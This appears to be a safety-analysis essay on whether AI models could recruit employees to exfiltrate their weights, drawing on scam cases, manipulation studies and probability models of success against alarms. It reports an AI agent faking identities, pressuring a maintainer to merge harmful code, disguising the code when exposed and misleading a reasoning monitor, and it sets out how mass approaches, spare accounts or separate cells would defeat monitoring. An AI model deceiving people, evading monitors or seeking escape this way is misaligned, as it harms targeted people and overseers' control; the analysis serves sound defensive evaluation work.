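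In 2026 OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that was probably operating in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the scammers used the model to invent personas, write and translate messages, and forge documents. They ran romance, investment and gambling frauds, posed as police, and may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI had the scammers' conversations with ChatGPT but began investigating only after a lead from WhatsApp. It could not verify how much money the victims lost, because the payments took place elsewhere.

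The scammers in another Cambodian operation left much plainer evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted men who clicked on an advertisement, and human workers using ChatGPT later took over. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each victim. They had to tell the model what they were doing to get its help. A model recruiting people for its own purposes would not have to explain itself to anyone, although its notes or reasoning might reveal what it was doing.

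Targets sometimes notice first. In OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), an account of an earlier Cambodian case, some conversations ended with the target calling it a scam or telling the scammer to go away. But a target who complains only to the scammer hasn't alerted anyone else. Recruiters also try to keep targets quiet. The Poipet scammers asked people to keep the conversations secret, and a group posing as lawyers drew up fake confidentiality agreements. A target who has already broken a small rule has another reason not to tell anyone, so targets may well become less likely to raise an alarm as a relationship develops.

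An employer can monitor what its staff do as well as what they read. Copying a model to an outside server means moving a very large amount of data, which is easier to spot than a friendly conversation. But the employer has to block the transfer before it finishes, because detecting it afterwards is too late. Victims can also be better at detecting an attack than the company running the model. As IST points out, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, and nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government disclosed that summer.

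### The AI Security Institute incident

The British incident is the closest of these to recruitment, because the agent tried to deceive people. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses for security challenges. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

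In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent timed its fake endorsements to look like independent opinions. The agent also messaged developers directly. The maintainer refused to approve the code. When someone publicly identified it as malicious, the agent altered its earlier work to look harmless, claimed that the code had got in by accident, and considered starting again under a new name.

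Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete the challenge, and the maintainer's approval would have helped. It tried to get a person with access to do something harmful without realising it, which counts as attempted recruitment if recruitment is defined by what the person does. One maintainer's refusal is very little evidence about *p*. AISI itself thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success.

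The people who saw through the agent could not switch it off, and it carried on after they had exposed it, while the AISI staff who could switch it off were not following its conversations. The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started reading the agent's record within minutes, found the proposed code, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The record also showed that, at one point before the alert, a smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning had refused to continue, stating that it would not help with such plans. AISI had no monitor watching the runs as they happened, so the refusal did not stop anything.

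AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, and began scanning about 40,000 older ones. It found no harm from the incident. By October it had introduced real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and was resuming most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters, which the public cannot do. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. AISI warned that it had seen only a few events and could not tell how likely they would be elsewhere. It was also unsure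 when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world.

### Recognising manipulation in a conversation

Even a reviewer who reads a conversation in time may not recognise what is wrong with it. When Gressel and colleagues tested commercial filters on romance-baiting messages, the filters flagged few of them, and did so for the wrong reasons. People do better, but they don't always agree with each other.

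In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people talked to chatbots, some of which were pursuing a hidden incentive. Two trained raters scored 17 of the conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5 and gave the same score only 35 per cent of the time. Their disagreements were often small, however, and a measure of agreement that allows for this was 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.57. The raters were much better at the simpler job of telling the two kinds of chatbot apart. They gave the manipulative chatbots an average of 4.54 for pursuing a hidden incentive and the others 1.42.

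This is encouraging for a developer, but a company's reviewers would have a harder job, because manipulation was common in the experiment and would presumably be very rare in an office. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations a day, of which ten are attempts at recruitment. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else will produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewers who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully, and a company that raises the threshold to reduce false alarms will miss more real attempts.

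Other tests make recognition easier than it would be in practice. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), two graduate students labelled 100 examples of how people manipulate information and agreed on 83 per cent. But they had the full background to each example, whereas a monitor may have only the conversation. *HRGuard* (2026) tests a detector of relationship manipulation on 1,000 constructed five-turn dialogues, in which the requests become more openly practical with each turn. A recruiter who waits eight weeks before asking for anything would produce a very different conversation.

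A monitor can also read the model's reasoning, which may contain things it would never write to a target. This works badly if the model has convinced itself that its behaviour is acceptable. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in a simulation and changed the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real, but it still attacked in every sample they observed when left to get on with the task. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

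While attacking, the model often stated that its targets were simulated and gave poor reasons for thinking so. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The models were in fact in a simulation, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside one.

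Anthropic found that this kind of reasoning can mislead a monitor. When it tested its newer monitors on its earlier incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But one that reads the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's explanations that nothing real was at stake. An AI that had convinced itself that an employee was authorised to share a file might leave an equally innocent-looking record. A monitor that judges the actions without seeing the explanations may help. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw only single results from the incident were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy that had been working on the task.

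### Models without a provider's log

All of this assumes that the provider can see the model's conversations. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running locally. OpenAI learned about this effort only because the user gave ChatGPT the reports to edit.

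A developer that releases a model's weights therefore can't count its own logs towards the alarm rate. Employers, platforms and targets may still notice, but none of them is likely to see the whole campaign. They also couldn't switch the model off, so to stop the campaign after an alarm, someone would have to find the person running it or cut off the accounts it uses.

The harmful act in the rewritten claim would have the same result. Once an employee copies the model to an outside server, the copy runs where the company cannot watch or reach it.

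### The race between success and alarm

Suppose that an AI approaches people one at a time and that the first alarm ends everything. Each approach succeeds with probability *p*, raises an alarm with probability *d*, or does neither, in which case the AI moves on to the next person. It can succeed on the first approach, or on the second if the first did neither, and so on. Adding up all these possibilities gives

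P(success comes first) = p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p / (p + d)

With a *p* of 0.1 per cent and a *d* of 1 per cent, the chance is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 per cent. Having more targets does not raise it, because the campaign ends after 91 approaches on average. If there are only *N* targets, the result has to be multiplied by 1 − (1 − p − d)^N, which makes almost no difference for 400 employees. Without alarms, the chance with 400 employees would be 33 per cent.

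To satisfy the rewritten claim by this route, p / (p + d) must be no more than 0.1 per cent, so *d* must be at least 999 times *p*:

| Per-target success rate (*p*) | Alarm rate needed (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | about 10% |
| 0.001% | about 1% |

In the first row, every failed approach would have to trigger an alarm. Monitoring cannot ensure that, so a developer who relies on monitoring also needs evidence that *p* is low.

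Some of an AI's weaknesses both lower *p* and raise *d*, which reduces its chance of success in two ways because only the ratio of *p* to *d* matters. For example, an assistant that mentions one employee's divorce to another is less likely to win the second employee over and more likely to be reported. If such mistakes halve *p* and double *d*, the chance of success falls from 9 to about 2 per cent. But if an AI can pick out people who won't report it, and this cuts *d* to 0.1 per cent, it has an even chance of success in a long campaign.

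The order of events changes when the AI approaches everyone at once. If it makes a quick request and the answers arrive before anyone can act, alarms make no difference and the many-attempts formula applies again. If it starts 400 slow relationships on the same day, any alarm is likely to come before the first success, so the AI needs all 400 people to keep quiet. The chance that nobody raises an alarm and at least one person helps is

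(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − d)^N

| How the AI approaches 400 employees | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One at a time, stopping at the first alarm | 9% |
| All at once, with successes before anyone can act | 33% |
| All at once, with alarms before any success | 0.6% |

A mass approach therefore helps an AI that needs something quick but hurts one that needs to build trust. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer worried mainly about cultivated insiders, although 0.6 per cent is still six times the limit.

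For quick requests, the AI's chance of success depends heavily on how long it has before somebody stops it. At 100 people an hour and a *p* of 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent if the company stops it after one hour and above 99.9 per cent if the company takes three days. AISI reacted to its alert within an hour, but the agent had already been active for about three days.

These calculations also assume that each approach has the same, independent chance of raising an alarm. But a monitor that misses one attempt will probably miss the next one like it. Suppose there is an even chance that the monitor cannot detect the AI's method, so that *d* is zero, and an even chance that *d* is 2 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the AI's chance of success, with 400 employees to approach one at a time, rises from 9 to about 19 per cent. A developer should therefore test a monitor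 on many methods of manipulation as well as many examples of one.

The alarm rate may also change from one model to the next. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that researchers poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

### Deterrence and shutdown

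A human recruiter has more to lose than an AI if someone raises the alarm. Officers can be arrested or expelled, so they pass up approaches that might have worked, as the CIA nearly did with Tolkachev. An AI cannot go to prison. The threat of being switched off might deter a model that cared about continuing to run, but a developer would need evidence that its model cares. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in the Hugging Face attack risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which suggests that losing a single copy may not matter much.

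A human network, on the other hand, is harder to stop. Russia's handlers keep their agents in separate compartments, so an arrest in one cell need not expose the rest. Each cell then runs its own race. If there are *M* cells with the same *p* and *d* as before, and each can approach as many people as it likes, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (d / (p + d))^M

With ten cells, this is about 61 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a single campaign that ends at the first alarm. An AI is like the single campaign if all its instances run on one company's computers, however many there are. AISI stopped every run and cut off internal access to the most capable models, and Anthropic stopped all its security exercises on the day it saw signs of trouble.

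The possibility of being shut down is probably an AI recruiter's biggest disadvantage, but it depends on somebody being willing to do it. AISI and Anthropic were stopping tests. Shutting down a product that thousands of customers rely on is much more expensive, and one employee's complaint about a strange request might not be enough to make a company do it. The company might instead restrict one account and leave the other instances running.

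Customers can also split one AI into several cells. If ten companies use the same assistant, keep their own logs and tell nobody about odd behaviour, an alarm at one company will not stop the assistant at the other nine. The chance that it succeeds somewhere is then 61 per cent again. A developer that counts on stopping every instance at once should be able to name the person who would receive all ten companies' reports and has the authority to act on the first one.

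## Testing the claim and recalculating it for three deployments

Every calculation so far has used an invented value of *p*, the per-target success rate. Nobody seems to have published a measured value for recruitment. The nearest evidence comes from tests of manipulation, in which a model tries to change what volunteers believe and do.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view of a question from 0 to 100, learned more about the question, and rated their view again. About a third read a set of cards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro. Both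 the cards and the model favoured one side.

The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. For half of the people who talked to it, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. For the other half, they named no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or make up facts.

The researchers counted two kinds of change in belief: moving further in the direction a participant already leaned, and switching sides. They then offered each participant two chances to act, one of which cost money.

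| Subject | Decision | Free action | Action that costs money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe and a risky fund | Ask to speak to a financial adviser | Stake a $1 bonus on the chosen strategy |
| Health | Choose between two supplements | Ask to speak to a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply |

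The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, as the researchers explained to everyone afterwards.

The three groups (cards, model with manipulative instructions, model without them) differed significantly on both measures of belief in all three subjects, but on only two of the six measures of action, signing petitions and staking money on an investment. The model did best in finance and worst in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did.

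Recruitment needs an action, and a changed opinion often didn't lead to one, even when acting cost only a dollar or two. A developer could take some comfort from this, but the study compared the model with one-sided cards, so a result of "no difference" could occur even if many people acted in both groups. The main results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with the model to the odds with the cards, so they don't give *p* directly. If the model doubles the odds, an outcome that happens 10 per cent of the time rises to about 18 per cent, and one that happens 0.05 per cent of the time rises to about 0.1 per cent. To estimate *p*, a reviewer has to know how often people would do the thing anyway, and nobody knows that for copying a model to an outside server.

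The study also used a second language model to check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulation techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8 per cent when they had not. Yet the persuading model was about equally successful on most measures with or without that request. People's beliefs changed less when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups or tried to make people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number they tested.

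This weakens some control arguments. A monitor that searches for guilt, fear and false urgency would have found far less in the version that avoided them, even though that version was usually about as persuasive.

The results also transferred poorly between countries and subjects. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. A result about investment funds is therefore a poor guide to supplements, and presumably a worse one to passwords. A company that tests its assistant on staff in London should not assume that the result holds for its office in Bangalore.

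### The manipulation threshold and Gemini's results

Google DeepMind (2025) added a manipulation threshold to its safety framework in September 2025. The threshold is one of the company's "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm.

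The company tested Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold before releasing it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people in Britain took part, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read cards. The model did better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold or come near the lower level that triggers an alert.

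The comparison with the older model is weaker than it sounds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, point out that Gemini 3 Pro's estimated odds of getting people to switch sides were more than twice its predecessor's. The margins of error were too wide to tell whether the difference was real. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the newer model is more persuasive. The data are too noisy to support that, but the researchers are right that failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The nine experiments don't settle the question, because they tested only the newer model.

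Gemini 3 Pro is no longer current. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has its own assessment of harmful manipulation, with sections on threat models and independent external testing. A developer who builds on a current Gemini model should cite that model's assessment, because the November 2025 pass was for Gemini 3 Pro.

In any case, a pass on the manipulation tests would be evidence about people misusing the model, not about the model recruiting people for its own purposes. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists manipulation under misuse, which means a person using the model to manipulate others. It deals separately with misalignment, where a model pursues its own aims, and the misalignment tests for Gemini 3 Pro measured stealth and situational awareness. A model that recruits an employee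 for its own purposes needs some of what each set of tests measures, so a reviewer should ask which team was responsible for testing the combination. The RobotCorp paper leaves a similar gap between its two safety cases.

The threshold also concerns large effects on many people, so a model could fall well short of changing behaviour "systematically" and still win over the one system administrator it needs.

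### Refusing and being unable

A model can fail a test of recruitment because it refuses to try. Kowal and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often models try to persuade someone of something harmful. They gave each model a statement to argue for and a reply from a doubtful user, but did not measure whether its arguments would have convinced anyone.

On plainly harmful subjects such as terrorism and human trafficking, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried 35 per cent of the time. Small changes to the set-up greatly affected Gemini 3 Pro's rate. It fell to 75 per cent when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, and from about 90 to about 25 per cent when they switched the model from low to high reasoning.

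Nobody would conclude from these figures that GPT-5.1 argues less well than Gemini 3 Pro. The difference is in what their developers trained them to refuse. In the calculation, the two things are separate factors:

P(success) = P(the model tries) × P(success if it tries)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model tries to recruit someone 2 per cent of the time and succeeds in 5 per cent of those attempts. A tester who counts only outcomes will report a success rate of 0.1 per cent. If someone finds a wording the model doesn't refuse, or trains the refusals out of it, the rate rises to 5 per cent without the model learning anything new.

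An inability claim is about the second factor. Refusals only partly support a different argument, the trustworthiness argument that the model would not try. Kowal and colleagues tested whether models follow harmful instructions, but in the AISI incident an agent invented identities to press a software maintainer without being instructed to deceive anyone. A model might refuse every user who asks it to recruit someone and still recruit people in pursuit of its own goal.

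Refusals were also least common for requests close to what a misaligned recruiter would argue for. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused to argue for terrorism, but they refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI.

### What the tests leave out

Akbulut and colleagues studied single text sessions between one person and a model. They note that companionship, romance, mental health and manipulation aimed at vulnerable people remain untested. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a public summary of the work, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company plans to test audio, video and models that can take actions.

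Each omission affects the calculation differently. A single session can't show what happens after eight weeks of friendly conversation, so it may understate the chance that a target agrees. It also can't show whether the model would forget a name or contradict its own story over that time, so it may just as easily overstate the model's ability to keep a relationship going. Leaving out vulnerable people understates the risk. A study that gives each participant one conversation holds the number of attempts fixed.

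About 6,700 people talked to the model in the study, more than the 4,600 trials needed to test for a *p* of 0.1 per cent, so a large developer can run a test of that size. It is harder to find a request that resembles the harmful act and that testers can ethically make.

### Tests a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who receives an inability claim about recruitment could reasonably ask for these:

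1. Tests on a version of the model that developers have trained not to refuse, with the share of attempts reported separately from the share of successes.
2. Harmless requests that break a minor rule, made to people who already use the assistant. Testers should count how many comply, how many check with a colleague, and how many report it.
3. A repeat of any failed test with the monitors off and the missing resource supplied, whether that is money, an account or an accurate record of earlier conversations.
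4. A trial that lasts as long as relationships in the real deployment can last, and a check at the end that the model was still trying.
5. Results for each person as well as the average. Several requests to the same people would show whether a few of them account for most of the successes.
6. A trial campaign against simulated staff, in which many copies run together and can share what they learn. This would show how many people they can contact in an hour, though not how real people would respond.
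7. A drill in which testers plant suspicious approaches among the assistant's real conversations, and time how long it takes before somebody stops every copy.
8. An attempt to carry out the harmful act with an ordinary employee's permissions.

The drill and the counts of people who check and people who report are evidence about safeguards, so they belong in a control argument. The rest of the evidence bears on the inability claim.

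None of these tests involves asking anyone to commit the harmful act, so they don't measure how many people would. Suppose 20 per cent of staff grant the assistant a small exception to the rules, and one in 200 of those would go on to copy the assistant to an outside server. Then *p* is 0.1 per cent. Testers can measure the 20 per cent, but the one in 200 is a guess. If the true figure is one in 20, *p* is ten times as high. A developer should state this guess and give reasons for it, because the whole claim may depend on it.

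The gap exists for good ethical reasons. Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and invented charities because, they write, causing participants real harm would be indefensible. A committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the work, and participants had to pass a quiz on the debriefing before they left. Kowal and colleagues say nobody can ethically test whether a model's arguments for terrorism work on people. King says DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

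Employees also can't consent to a test they don't know about, but they will be on their guard if they know the assistant will test them this week. A general warning to expect tests, like the one in the German phishing study, is a reasonable compromise, but the developer should then treat the measured success rate as a low estimate.

The developer also can't assume that people in crisis respond like everyone else, and it should not include them in such tests to find out. It could measure how much the results vary among people it can safely test, such as between those who confide in the assistant and those who only use it for spreadsheets, and then allow for an even more susceptible group. This allowance would be rough, but omitting it would mean assuming that people in crisis face no extra risk.

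### Three deployments

Until somebody runs these tests, a reviewer can at least identify which assumptions a claim depends on. The calculation below applies the invented example to three deployments. All its numbers are illustrative, including the *p* of 0.1 per cent and the alarm rate, *d*, of 2 per cent.

The first deployment is an assistant inside a company with 200 staff. The assistant approaches people one at a time, the company logs its conversations, and the first alarm stops it for good. The second is an agent with internet access that contacts 10,000 people before anyone acts on an alarm. The third is a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computers. An alarm closes the account that sent the message, but the campaign continues from another account.

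The last column shows the result if the AI's handicaps, such as having no body, no money and no verifiable identity, together make it a tenth as likely to succeed with each person.

| Deployment | What an alarm does | Chance of at least one success, *p* = 0.1% | Chance of at least one success, *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant, 200 staff | Ends the campaign | about 5% | about 0.5% |
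| Internet agent, 10,000 people | Comes too late | above 99.9% | 63% |
| Downloaded model, about 10,000 people | Closes one account | above 99.9% | 63% |

The office figures come from the formula for a race between success and alarm, and the internet figures come from the formula for many independent attempts. The handicaps cut the assistant's chance of success tenfold but the agent's by only about a third. The agent needs only one recruit, and at a *p* of 0.1 per cent it can expect ten, so it can lose most of them and still have enough. The handicaps would have to make the agent nearly 200 times less likely to succeed with each person to bring its overall chance down to the assistant's original 5 per cent.

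Using the same *p* for all three deployments makes them easy to compare but isn't realistic, because strangers on the internet cannot copy a model from a company's servers. For the agent and the downloaded model, the claim would have to be about an act that a stranger can commit, such as arson, and *p* would be the chance of that act.

**The office assistant.** This result depends most on the assistant approaching people one at a time. An office assistant talks to most of the staff every day, so a model trying to recruit someone would have no reason to approach them in turn. If it made a quick request to all 200 at once and got its answers before anyone reacted, its chance of success would rise from 5 to 18 per cent, or from 0.5 to 2 per cent with the handicaps. These higher figures would also apply if it approached people one at a time and nobody raised an alarm.

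A reviewer can look for both failures. Similar requests to several employees on the same day would show that the assistant isn't approaching them one at a time. The company could prevent this by holding any request about permissions or file transfers until a second person approves it. The alarm rate is also easy to check roughly. If testers plant 200 suspicious approaches and *d* really is 2 per cent, they should expect about four alarms. They would have less than a 2 per cent chance of getting none, so a test with no alarms would be a strong reason to abandon the figure.

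The internet agent's chance of success depends mainly on how many people it reaches before somebody stops it. If it had to stop after 100 new contacts until a person reviewed its messages, its chance of success before the review would fall to about 10 per cent, or 1 per cent with the handicaps. Without a limit, better monitoring helps only if it is faster than the agent.

The reviewer should use the drill and the trial campaign to compare how long a shutdown takes with how many people the agent can write to in that time. A limit on email also fails if the agent can reach people through contact forms, job advertisements or an account it opened itself, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it found a free email provider. An account or channel missing from the deployment record is a sign that the limit no longer holds.

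**The downloaded model.** The number of accounts decides this case. At an alarm rate of 2 per cent, an account lasts for about 50 approaches on average, so a campaign that reaches about 10,000 people uses up around 200 of them. Each account then runs its own race against the alarm:

| Accounts available | Chance of at least one success, *p* = 0.1% | Chance of at least one success, *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
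| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 62% | about 10% |
| 200 | above 99.9% | 63% |

With one account, the downloaded model is no more dangerous than the office assistant, but the developer does not control how many accounts it has. Platforms can make accounts scarce for a while, though Russia's recruiters on Telegram bought more.

The last column is also hard to rely on for a downloaded model, because the tenfold handicap depends on conditions that the developer no longer chooses. Whoever runs the model can give it money, a better memory and a stolen identity, and can train away its refusals.

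A reviewer would have trouble noticing any of this because the developer receives no logs. The best signs would be outside reports, such as a platform reporting that near-identical messages reappeared from new accounts soon after it closed the old ones. A year without such reports would be weak evidence that nothing had happened.

### What each deployment lets a developer say

The office assistant can support a control argument, provided the developer has evidence that *p* is about 0.01 per cent and enforces the conditions:

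> The company logs every conversation, a second person approves any request about permissions or file transfers, and a named officer can stop every copy of the assistant at the first alarm. Under these conditions, the chance that the assistant gets any of the 200 staff to copy it to an outside server this quarter is below 1 per cent.

This is weaker than the rewritten claim, which allowed 0.1 per cent and would take an alarm rate of about 10 per cent.

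An inability claim is possible for the same office if very few people have the necessary access. Suppose that only five of the 200 staff can copy the model, and that the other 195 can't help them or get the access themselves. Even without any alarms, the chance of success at a *p* of 0.01 per cent is then about 0.05 per cent. The developer could write:

> With all monitoring off, this version of the assistant, with its current tools and memory, has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting any of the five people who can copy it to do so this quarter.

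To support this claim, the developer would need about 23,000 trials without a success or other evidence of similar strength. The claim would lapse once a sixth person received access, unless the developer recalculated it.

The internet agent, as described, supports neither kind of argument. For an inability claim that met the 0.1 per cent limit, *p* would have to be below one in 10 million, and no test with human participants could show that. With an enforced limit on contacts, the developer could begin to build a control argument, and until then the accurate wording is modest:

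> The developer has not shown that this agent could not recruit a stranger. The agent can contact at most 100 new people before a person reviews its messages.

For the downloaded model, the developer has given up the controls, so only an inability claim would help, and it would have to hold for every set of tools, accounts and instructions that anybody might add. No existing test comes close to supporting that. The developer can still publish what it found, as long as it presents this as a test result and not as a safety claim:

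> In 5,000 trials with refusals removed, this version of the model did not get any participant to grant the test request. The developer does not know how it would perform with other tools or other people, and cannot stop copies that others run.
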